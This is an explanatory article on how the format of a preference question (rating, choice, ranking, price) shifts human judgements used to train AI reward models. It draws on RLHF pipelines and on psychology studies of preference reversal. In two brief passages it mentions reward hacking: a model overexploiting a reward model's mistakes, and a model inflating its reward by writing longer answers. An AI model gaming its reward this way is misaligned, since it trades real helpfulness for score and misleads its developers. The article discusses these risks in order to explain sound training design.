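# Elicitation Format Effects in Human Preference Data for AI Training

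## How human judgements become training rewards

Elicitation format effects are changes in a recorded preference caused by how someone asks for it rather than by the things being compared. For example, a reader may give one essay a higher score when rating two separately, but choose the other when asked which is better. These effects matter in artificial intelligence because developers train language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) partly on what people say they prefer. Paid workers judge a model's outputs, and developers turn those judgements into numbers that guide further training.

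This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers use "rater", "annotator" and "labeler" interchangeably for the person who judges an output. The elicitation format is how the developer asks for that judgement: the answers on offer, the screen layout, the order of the items and the wording of the instructions.

### Where developers still use human preferences

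*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two other sources of reward now used alongside human feedback. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. An AI judge scores the answer on each criterion and combines the scores into a single number.

Automatic checks only work for tasks with right answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset from the chip maker Nvidia, gives the example of an engaging story, whose creativity, pace and plot nobody can easily verify. Rubrics cover more tasks, but they can depend on preference data. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a method for models that generate more than text, an AI model writes five candidate rubrics for each pair of outputs that already has a preference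 label, and a verifier discards or refines any rubric that fails to reproduce the label. A badly recorded preference would therefore affect the rubric too.

Large developers confirm that they still collect human preference data, but they don't say how much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions workers who help improve its models through "preference selection". Google (2026) lists human preference data in a summary of Gemini's training data, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists it. Business customers can add their own preference data, and Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains how to tune a model on pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses when preferences are hard to define in other ways. Nathan Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the balance between human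 and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

### One judgement, from the screen to the trained model

A prompt in Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of the course that goes with the textbook, asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B attributes the color to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". Most raters would presumably prefer A. How that preference is used in training depends on the pipeline. This example assumes that the pair goes through HelpSteer3, because it is one of the few recent pipelines with a public description.

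The rater sees the prompt and both responses and chooses one of seven options. Six are comparative: Response 1 or Response 2 is much better, better or slightly better. The seventh is that neither response is valid. The comparative options are scored from −3 (Response 1 much better) to +3 (Response 2 much better), with no zero and no option for "equally good". The rater also writes a justification of one or two sentences, and may search the internet but may not use a language model.

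Three to five raters do this independently. If four of them see A as Response 1 and answer −3, −2, −2 and +1, the procedure keeps the three answers closest together, averages them to −2.33 and rounds to −2. The fourth rater's slight preference for B does not affect the label. If the three closest answers are still more than two points apart, the pair is dropped, and if their average rounds to zero, the pair is not used to train the reward model. In the previous release, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) removed 10% of tasks because the answers were too far apart, then 22% of the remaining pairs because the average rounded to zero. The closest calls, where one might expect the format to matter most, are the most likely to be removed.

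Each comparison is recorded as a label such as "A over B, strength 2". These labels are used to train a reward model, which is a language model with a final layer that turns a prompt and a response into one number. The reward model receives the texts and the label, but not a description of the screen on which the rater made the judgement.

In the last step, the model that users will talk to writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this sequence to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. Their basic training objective for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ was

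$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ the same model before this stage. The second term is a price on drifting away from the starting point. It is there because a model that chases the score too hard ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

The choice of judgements used to build a reward model can greatly affect the model trained with it. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct separately with different reward models. The reward model built from English-language judgements raised Llama's score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0. The one built from multilingual judgements raised it only to 69.8. The two sets of judgements differ in prompts, raters and vendor, so the gap does not measure any effect of format.

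### From choices to scores

The formula that turns choices into scores dates from 1952 and carries the names of its authors, Bradley and Terry. It gives each response a strength $p$, and the chance of choosing A over B is A's share of the total, $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a neural network that can output any number, so one writes $p = e^{r}$ and gets

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

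Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins 73% of the time. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference between them.

The training loss for one comparison is

$$-\log\big(\mathrm{sigmoid}(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

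If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training takes a larger step, which moves the two scores towards each other. For a pair that many raters judge, the average loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the share of raters who chose A. A 73 to 27 split therefore produces a score difference of 1, and anything that changes the split, including the screen layout, also changes the score difference.

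A variant multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference. With a strength of 2, the loss in our sky example would be 0.63 instead of 0.31. In Wang and colleagues' tests on the HelpSteer2 data, this scaled version scored 92.7 on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better response, while the plain version scored 91.5.

Ratings need a different loss because each rating concerns a single response. The reward model predicts the number the rater will give, and the loss is the squared error, $(\text{predicted} - \text{given})^2$. On HelpSteer2's helpfulness scale, from 0 to 4, a prediction of 3.2 gives a loss of $(3.2-4)^2 = 0.64$ if the rater marked the response 4, and 0.04 if the rater marked it 3. For a response with many ratings, the prediction that minimises this loss is their mean. A rater who is generous to every response therefore pushes all the scores up,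 which doesn't happen under Bradley-Terry because the generosity cancels.

### The formats in use

The simplest format is the rating, a score for one response on a fixed scale such as 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Some interfaces, such as the public comparison site Arena, also allow ties. In a graded comparison, the rater also indicates how much better the preferred response is. Lambert gives a five-point version with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point version from Anthropic's early work that has no middle, so the rater must favor one response. A ranking puts three or more responses in order. A thumbs up or down marks a single response as good or bad. Image generators often show several pictures and record which one the user picks.

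Developers mostly train on comparisons and treat ratings as secondary. Many pipelines, including Anthropic's early one, reduce a graded answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards much of the detail. Rankings produce many comparisons from one task. Ouyang and colleagues had raters order between four and nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. These pairs are not independent. When the team shuffled them into one dataset as if they were, a single pass of training was enough to overfit the reward model, so they had to keep the pairs from each ranking together in one batch element.

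### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same answer to the same item. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. Retest agreement is the share of items on which the same rater gives the same answer when asked again. The flip rate is one minus retest agreement, so a rater who repeats 85 answers out of 100 has a flip rate of 15%. Retest agreement can be perfect even when inter-rater agreement is zero, as when one rater always picks the shorter response and another always picks the longer one.

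Raw agreement flatters raters, because two people who click at random will still match half the time on a two-way choice. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater chooses each answer. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs. Both choose A on 40 and both choose B on 30, so $p_o$ is 0.70. The first rater chose A 60 times and the second 50 times. By chance they would both choose A on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs and both choose B on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so $p_e$ is 0.50. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

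Agreement on graded answers can be measured with a weighted kappa, in which the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of its size, so −3 against +3 is penalised nine times as heavily as −1 against +1. On HelpSteer2's raw preferences it was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar answers per task and dropped the widest disagreements, and to 0.878 after they also removed tasks whose average preference was zero. Most of that rise is nearly automatic, since the procedure selects for agreement. Because 0.878 describes only the labels that were kept, 0.489 is the better guide to how far the raters agreed.

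High agreement between raters does not show that their answers are right. If the longer response is not always in the same position and every rater always picks it, kappa is 1, even if some of the shorter responses are better.

### The assumption underneath, and two kinds of error

In the Bradley-Terry formula, a score depends only on the prompt and the response, with no term for the screen layout, the instructions or the previous question. The pipeline therefore assumes that the question's format does not affect the answer, so the same raters should split in the same proportions under any format, apart from chance variation.

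Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation, "not a law of nature", and argues more bluntly in *Lecture 8* that real preferences drift, depend on context and framing, and can be circular. The model does not allow circular preferences. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the scores in each pair differ by about 1, so A scores about 2 higher than C and must beat it 88% of the time. Lambert also finds little research on how subtle changes to the interface affect the people who use it.

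HelpSteer3's raters all had the same seven options, but the labels from one vendor's raters cluster near −2 and +2, while those from the other vendor's raters, who did the multilingual part, cluster near 0. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first vendor trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give firmer judgements. They also say the multilingual prompts may have been easier, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

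How much it matters if the assumption fails depends on the kind of error this introduces. Random noise cancels out over many judgements. Suppose 60% of raters would choose A over B. With 25 judgements, B will win the majority by chance about 15% of the time; with 2,500, practically never. Careless clicks are nearly as harmless. If one click in ten lands on the wrong response at random, A's share falls from 60% to 58% and the score difference from 0.41 to 0.32, but A stays ahead. Noise of this sort makes the scores less accurate, but a developer can still find the right order by buying more data.

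A systematic shift pushes the average in one direction, so more data can make a developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. Suppose two responses are equally good, but raters slightly favour whichever comes second, and the developer always puts the new model's response second. The new model's response wins 55% of the time. After 100 judgements, that could be luck. After 10,000, it is ten standard errors from an even split, and the developer is very sure of a difference that does not exist.

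Whether a rater's habit produces random noise or systematic bias depends partly on the design. If the developer shuffles the order of the responses, a tendency to choose the second one helps each model equally often and becomes noise. Shuffling doesn't remove a tendency to choose longer responses, because length is a property of the response itself, so a model in training can raise its reward by writing more.

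## Why the form of a question can change the answer

Long before anyone trained a chatbot on human feedback, psychologists used gambles, dictionaries and job candidates to test whether the format of a question affects the answer. They found that people can prefer one option when asked one way and the other when asked another way, and that the direction of the change is often predictable. Most of the participants were students and most of the purchases were hypothetical, so these experiments can't show how large the effects are when people judge chatbot answers, but they can help identify which effects to look for.

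### Choosing a bet and putting a price on it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

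Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. Yet 127 of the 173 students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. This is a preference reversal. Across the six pairs in the main analysis, the answers divided like this:

| | Asked more for the safe bet | Asked more for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

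Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless answers could explain the table. Suppose that a share $p$ of true preferences are for the safe bet, and that people slip at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. If $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are the four cells, read left to right and top to bottom, the slip rates cancel out and leave

$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

The left side is at most 0.25, which it reaches when $p$ is one half. The right side is about 0.29, and it is also above 0.25 in the other two experiments, so no mixture of true preferences and random slips fits the results. The model is crude because it uses the same slip rates for everyone, but random slips also don't explain why reversals in one direction outnumber the others by more than ten to one.

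The students who reversed their preference were also about as sure of their choices as those who didn't. On a four-point scale of how strongly they preferred the safe bet, those who later priced it lower averaged 3.10, and those who priced it higher averaged 3.06. A developer who kept only the strong preferences would keep these reversals too.

In the third experiment, 14 men played for real money on a roulette wheel, after the experimenter had reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. Six reversed in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so some of the time. In the interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic released, the student chose the safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but he priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. His reversal was so stable that asking him either question again would not have exposed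 the conflict.

The experimenter then explained to eleven of the men why their answers were inconsistent. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so after the experimenter showed how someone could drain their points by trading the bets back and forth, and two refused to change anything. It is hard to conclude much from the nine who changed, because the experimenter pressed harder when the men resisted.

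Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that a person who prices a bet starts from the prize, which is already in dollars, and adjusts downwards for the odds, but not far enough. A person choosing between bets has no such starting point. Their second experiment, with 49 pairs, supports this, because a bigger gap between the two prizes went with higher prices for the long shot (a correlation of 0.55) but had no relation to choices (−0.03). *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999), a later review, gives the general rule, known as the compatibility principle, that an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer.

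Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found the effect outside the laboratory, among casino patrons in Las Vegas, even for bets that lose money on average. Its size depends on the pricing question. When people in the second experiment named the most they would pay, rather than the least they would accept, the expected reversals fell to 27.1% of answers and the opposite kind rose to 12.7%.

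Numerical scores do not always conflict with choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic's earlier work found that ratings of how attractive a bet is follow the odds, as choices do. For chatbots, the predicted conflict therefore applies to questions that raters answer in the same unit as something in the text. Suppose a user asks how to cut a household bill. Answer A describes a step that saves $400 and works for four households in five, and answer B describes one that saves $1,600 and works for one in five. The average saving is $320 either way. Raters should tend to choose A and rate it higher on a scale from 1 to 5, but put a higher dollar value on B.

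### Choices follow the most important attribute

People who price a bet see it alone, unlike most raters of chatbot answers. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and colleagues, 2012, originally 1988) reports that the form of a question can change the answer even when both options are in view. In one of its experiments, described by Hsee and colleagues, candidate A for an engineering job scored 86 on technical skill and 76 on human relations, while candidate B scored 78 and 91. Most people asked to choose between them picked A. Others saw the same table with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the candidates equally attractive. Their numbers typically implied a preference for B.

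Suppose the missing figure is A's human relations score and someone writes 80. That person thinks A would need an 80 to be as good as B. A's actual score is only 76, so the answer implies a preference for B.

Tversky and colleagues concluded that the most important attribute, here technical skill, counts for more in a choice than in a matching task. This is called the prominence effect. A plausible reason is that people can settle a choice by picking the option that is better on the most important attribute, but to produce a number in a matching task they must work out how much of one quality makes up for a lack of the other.

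Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found the same pattern across more kinds of question. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose between options or said how strongly they preferred one than when they matched options or gave them a value in money. Ratings fell in between. On this evidence, a graded comparison like HelpSteer3's should give results similar to a plain choice.

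Some experiments by Nowlis and Simonson, described by Hsee and colleagues, are harder to reconcile with the prominence effect. Shoppers saw several products together. Those who chose one tended to prefer cheap products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, while those who rated how likely they were to buy each product favoured ones like a $179 Panasonic. Nowlis and Simonson argued that choosing favours attributes that are easy to compare, such as price, and that rating favours attributes with richer associations, such as brand. Whether this contradicts the prominence effect depends on whether price or quality mattered more to those shoppers. Researchers have to establish this in advance, because otherwise they could use the effect to explain either result.

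A test on chatbot answers should therefore begin by asking raters which quality matters most. Suppose they say accuracy. Every rater then sees the same two answers on one screen, where A is slightly more accurate and B is much better organised. Half the raters choose between the answers, and the other half score both. If the prominence effect carries over, the share of raters who choose A should be larger than the share who score A above B.

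### One at a time or side by side

Whether people see options together or separately can change their answers, even when the question stays the same. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 college students to imagine they were music majors in a used book store, planning to spend between $10 and $50 on a music dictionary. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new, while Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. One group saw both and said how much they would pay for each. The other two groups each saw only one dictionary and were not told about the other.

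Students who saw both A and B offered much more for B (t = 7.11), but students who saw only A offered more than students who saw only B. The second difference is weak on its own (t = 1.69, p = 0.1), but the change between the two settings is statistically significant (t = 4.56, p < 0.001). Every group answered in dollars, so the units of the answer cannot explain the change.

Hsee's explanation is that most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. People who see only one dictionary therefore rely mainly on the cover, which anyone can judge. People who see both can tell that B has twice as many entries as A, so the cover matters less to them. An attribute that is hard to judge on its own thus carries more weight in joint evaluation, where people see the options side by side, than in separate evaluation, where they see only one.

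If that is right, teaching people how to judge the difficult attribute should remove the reversal. Hsee tried this with 202 students and two CD changers. One held 5 discs and had a distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. Everyone learned that lower distortion means better sound. Half also learned that most machines fall between 0.002% and 0.012%. The average offers were:

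| What the students saw | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|
| Both machines, no range | $228 | $204 |
| One machine, no range | $212 | $256 |
| Both machines, with range | $222 | $186 |
| One machine, with range | $222 | $177 |

The reversal disappeared when the range was given. It was also absent in a study of televisions in which students could interpret neither quality score. The hypothesis predicts this, because the two attributes were equally hard to judge.

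Hsee and colleagues measured how much knowing the range of possible scores changes a rating. They asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential from 0 to 10, given her score on an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew nothing else about the exam gave an average rating of 5.13 to a score of 1,100 and 5.84 to a score of 1,400. Students who knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400 gave averages of 3.04 and 8.30. A rater who sees a single chatbot answer on an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position as the students who didn't know the range, and may give good and bad answers similar middling scores.

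When people evaluate options separately, they can even favour one that is plainly worse. Hsee (1998) found that people shown only one dinnerware set valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People shown both sets preferred the larger one. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), a blog post on examples collected by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reports the same pattern for baseball cards. People who saw only one package gave a lower value to ten valuable cards when three cheap ones were added.

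The reversal has appeared in many settings, including job offers, political candidates and disputes between neighbours, but its cause is less settled. Some of the studies set money against fairness, and the psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues suggested that people do what they want in separate evaluation and what they think they should in joint evaluation. Hsee and colleagues accept that this may explain those cases, but it doesn't explain why a fact about distortion would remove the effect.

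For chatbots, the hypothesis predicts that a flaw visible only by comparison should affect a pairwise choice but hardly affect separate ratings. For example, an answer about a painkiller that leaves out the warning about alcohol may read well alone but is obviously incomplete next to an answer that includes it. A flaw that anyone can see without a comparison, such as a broken table, should matter relatively more when raters score answers separately. Giving those raters a list of what a complete answer contains should shrink the difference between the two formats. Researchers have since compared the formats on real model outputs.

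Pairwise choices and one-at-a-time ratings differ in both the question and the layout, because a choice always involves evaluating the answers together. Telling which difference matters requires a third group that rates both answers side by side. Raters who score answers one at a time also usually remember earlier ones. Hsee and colleagues note that this brings some comparison back into separate evaluation, so the effect should be weaker when the same rater scores both answers in a row.

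### Scores bunch together and rankings force them apart

Survey researchers met a similar problem when they asked parents what they valued in children. The 1980 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, randomly gave people one of three versions of the question. In two versions, parents partially ranked 13 qualities by picking the three most desirable, the best of those, the three least important and the least important of all. In the third, they rated each quality from "not at all important" to "extremely important".

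*The measurement of values in surveys*, by Alwin and Krosnick, uses these data to compare the two methods, and a report for the survey programme, *The Measurement of Values for Children*, gives detailed results for 973 parents. Both methods put the qualities in nearly the same average order, with a correlation of 0.966. Honesty came first and "acting like a child should" came last in both. But the ratings bunched towards the top of the scale, and on average parents rated every quality as important.

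Rankings and ratings showed different relationships between the values. In the rankings, obedience and independent thinking were at opposite ends of one scale. In the ratings, parents who valued one tended to value the other too, with a correlation of 0.678 between the two groups of qualities. Parents' education, income, occupation, race and religion accounted for 44% of the variation in the ranking scale and 27% in the equivalent rating scale. According to the report, this is because some parents give high marks to everything, which hides the differences between them.

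However, some of the opposition between qualities in the rankings comes from arithmetic. Each parent's 13 ranking scores must add up to 39, so one quality can rise only if another falls. If the scores for each quality vary by the same amount, the average correlation between two qualities must be −1/12, whatever the parents believe. In a pairwise comparison, which has only two options, it must be −1. A rater who thinks both answers are excellent can't record that by choosing one.

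Researchers disagree about whether rankings or ratings are better. Alwin and Krosnick's data favoured rankings, but Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, reported evidence that ratings are more valid. Ratings are also faster to collect. The survey report cites an estimate that ranking takes three times as long.

A chatbot version of this experiment would give raters four competent answers to the same prompt, with half the raters scoring them from 1 to 5 and half ranking them. Averaged over hundreds of raters, the two orders should nearly match, but individual raters should give many tied scores. A rater who uses only 4 and 5, equally often and at random, will tie half of all pairs on average. Subtracting each rater's average score corrects for some raters being more generous than others, but it can't break ties. A dataset like HelpSteer3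 has only a few judgements per pair, so the close match between averages in the survey gives little assurance that scores and rankings would agree there.

### Preferences built while answering

Slovic drew findings like these together in a 1995 article on the construction of preference. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) summarises his account as saying that people build a preference on the spot from whatever considerations seem relevant, rather than consulting a complete ordering of options already in their heads. One of the 1971 gamblers, explaining why the long shot was worth more to him when he saw it alone, said that "it wasn't being compared with something". Wording can also change preferences, as when people choose differently after hearing of a 90% survival rate than after hearing of a 10% mortality rate.

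The rival view is that people have fixed preferences and report them with some noise. Raters could sometimes change their answers under either view, so a changed answer alone doesn't decide between them. The direction of many changes can, because noise doesn't explain why people give more weight to the prize when the question is about money, or to the number of entries when they see two dictionaries side by side.

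Constructed preferences can still be useful for training. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, which they regard as a weak but measurable preference that a developer can reasonably train on. They object to training on choices that vary with wording or presentation order, because a model should not learn from those variations. They distinguish both cases from non-attitudes, where the annotator has no opinion.

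Slovic's theory that people construct their preferences on the spot is hard to prove wrong, because almost any effect of format is consistent with it. The compatibility principle and the evaluability hypothesis are easier to prove wrong because each predicts which way the answer should move. Slovic's broader theory does suggest one test. Format should affect raters less when they can check an answer against a standard they already have, as with arithmetic, than when they judge the tone of a condolence letter. Close calls flip easily for any reason, so the arithmetic pairs and the letter pairs should be equally close to begin with, for example with 60% of raters choosing the same answer in each. If switching from choices to ratings then moved the arithmetic judgements as much as the judgements of tone, the theory would lose much of its support.

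## Rating responses one by one versus choosing between two

Developers sometimes collect ratings and then train on them as if they were choices. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes a simple method that pairs the highest-rated response to a prompt with a random lower-rated one and records the higher-rated one as preferred. Researchers converted UltraFeedback, a public dataset of scores, this way. The method assumes that a rater who gives A a 6 and B a 4 would also choose A over B.

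Four studies have tested that assumption on chatbot answers, and their results seem to conflict at first. In one, the two formats agree on only about 40% of pairs, while in another, the strength of the preference correlates at 0.90 with the gap between the ratings.

### Two groups of raters

The 40% figure comes from *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023). They had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions, then drew 500 pairs of these responses for people to judge. Some raters saw one response at a time and scored it from 1 to 7. Others saw both responses and chose the better one or marked them as equal (termed "rankings" in the paper). All raters had the same guidelines, which asked them to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and to use their own judgement. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 also judged about 42,000 pairs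 in both formats.

Bansal and colleagues compared the formats by turning each pair of ratings into a choice. A response rated 5 counted as preferred over one rated 4, and equal scores counted as a tie. The result matched the direct choice for 40.6% of the pairs that people judged and 42% of those that GPT-3.5 judged, so the formats disagreed about 60% of the time.

The paper's appendix shows that the human figure compares different people, so it doesn't show that individual raters contradict themselves more often than not. The raters were 26 workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, 13 in each format. Four workers judged each item, and the team combined the answers of three of them, picked at random, into one label. The 60% figure therefore mixes any effect of the format with ordinary differences between two small groups. Other random trios gave nearly the same result, with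 a standard deviation of 1.6 points, but they all came from the same 26 people.

Even the two ratings within a pair may come from different people. In the appendix's worked examples, the raters of the first response have different labels from the raters of the second. This could matter a good deal because people use rating scales very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of aesthetics, the strictest rater gave an average score of 2.30 and the most generous gave 3.65. If strict raters score the better response and generous raters score the other, the worse response can win. Pairwise choices avoid this problem because a rater's generosity cancels out.

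### What the 60% is made of

The table below covers all 500 human pairs, with the results of the converted ratings in the rows and the direct choices in the columns.

| | Chose "equal" | Chose response 1 | Chose response 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 40.8% |
| Response 1 rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
| Response 2 rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
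| Total | 30.9% | 32.0% | 37.1% | |

The two formats matched in 40.6% of pairs, the sum of three cells in the table. In another 45.0%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs, or 71 out of 500. These sums are calculated from the table and do not appear in the paper, which says that the whole 60% can yield "contradictory preferences". That description fits the 71 pairs but overstates the disagreement in the rest. The difference matters in training because a tie only leaves the developer without a usable comparison, whereas an opposite winner trains the reward model toward the reverse preference.

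About 207 pairs had a winner under both formats, and the winner differed between formats in 71 of them (34%). If the two groups had picked winners at random, they would have disagreed on about 50%.

Noise alone could produce the 34% disagreement. Suppose the format has no effect and each rater picks the better response 70% of the time. A majority of three raters then picks it 78% of the time, and two separate majorities disagree on 2 × 0.78 × 0.22 = 34% of pairs. Less noisy raters combined with a real format effect could give the same figure, and the table doesn't show which explanation is correct.

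The agreement is poor by any standard. Multiplying the row and column totals gives the agreement expected by chance, and from that the kappa:

$$p_e = 0.408 \times 0.309 + 0.291 \times 0.320 + 0.300 \times 0.371 = 0.33$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.406 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} = 0.11$$

A kappa of 0.11 is barely better than chance, but two raters using the same format didn't agree much better. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth rater's choice with the majority of the other three and reported 62.7% agreement. They used a more lenient rule here than for the headline figure, giving half credit when one side said "equal" and the other named a winner. Under the same rule, agreement between the formats is 40.6 + 45.0/2, or about 63%.

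The headline figure looks worse than the 62.7% only because the researchers scored it more strictly. Under the same scoring, moving from one format to the other changed the answers about as much as moving from three raters to a fourth. The format may still have had an effect. The comparison between formats used combined answers on both sides, which are less noisy than a single rater's, so without a format effect one would expect a result somewhat higher than 62.7%. Half credit is also a lenient way to score, since chance alone would earn about 56% on this table.

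The two formats also produced ties in different ways. The pairwise form labeled its tie option "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". People who scored one response at a time had no such warning and could not see that they were creating ties. About 80% of all scores were above 4, and human raters often gave a perfect 7, so many responses ended up with the same score. Rounding probably added more ties. To measure agreement between raters, Bansal and colleagues averaged three ratings and rounded to a whole number. If they did the same here, scores of 5, 6 and 6 for one response and 6, 6 and 7 for the other would both become 6, and the second response's small advantage would disappear.

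GPT-3.5's table looks similar, but its "equal" choices are cases where the model changed its answer. Bansal and colleagues made it choose one of the two responses, then asked again with the order swapped, and its answer changed for 47.1% of pairs. Ratings and choices favored opposite responses in only 8.9% of pairs, but that is 38% of the pairs where both produced a winner, and the kappa is just 0.06. With GPT-4, the strongest model they tried, overall disagreement between the two formats, counting ties, fell to 50%. These are 2023 models, so the figures may not apply to the AI judges that developers use now.

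### The same people in both formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) gave both formats to the same raters in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They took 720 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and recruited 33 graduate students in computer science. In one task, the students scored each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose A, B or neither and marked whether the difference was small or large. They did this second task at a different time and in a different order. Two students judged each pair. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

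This design makes it possible to compare the effect of changing the format with the effect of changing the person:

| | Same answer | Opposite winners | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same student, two formats | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |
| Two students, both rating | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Two students, both choosing | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |

The kappa here is weighted. A student who switched formats agreed with their own earlier answers slightly more often than two students using the same format agreed with each other.

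Dsouza and Kovatchev write that agreement was weaker across formats than within a format, and suggest that ratings and choices measure different things. But agreement within formats was higher only after they removed the pairs on which two students differed by three points or more. Removing those pairs raises agreement between students almost by definition, to 0.61 for ratings and 0.64 for choices. It has much less effect on the agreement between each student's rating and choice, which rose to 0.56.

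They also found that students mostly disagreed on different pairs in the two formats, with an overlap of about 25%. They conclude that the difficulty of a judgement depends more on the format than on the responses. But with two students per pair, disagreement is partly chance, so the overlap would be fairly low even if the same pairs were harder in both formats.

### Rankings, sliders and prices

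Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared more formats and used people's own conversations. In 2025 they invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots for an earlier dataset, PRISM, two years before. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- an unmodified version of Meta's Llama
- the same model fine-tuned on the pooled preferences of PRISM participants
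- a version also tuned to the person's own earlier ratings
- a Llama model with a description of the person in its prompt

Each participant repeated the exercise four times, once each on a topic of their choice, something related to their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. They first typed one prompt, saw answers from all four models and picked a favourite. Next, they chatted with the four models side by side for at least two minutes. They then ranked the models, rated each conversation on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers scored from 0 to 100, and gave the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10. Participants learned only at the end that the subscriptions were hypothetical.

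On average, the three formats put the models in the same order. The table shows each model's result relative to the unmodified one:

| | Odds of being ranked first | Rating (0 to 100) | Weekly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the person | 1.7 times | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Tuned to everyone | 1.6 times | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Description in the prompt | 0.8 times | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

The formats did differ on whether personal tuning beat pooled tuning. The slider ratings showed a small but statistically significant advantage for personal tuning of 1.46 points (p = 0.035). The share of first places showed no significant advantage (p = 0.31), and the $0.10 difference in price was borderline (p = 0.052). A developer who used sliders would therefore have had some reason to pick the personal version, but would have found no clear winner by asking only for a favourite.

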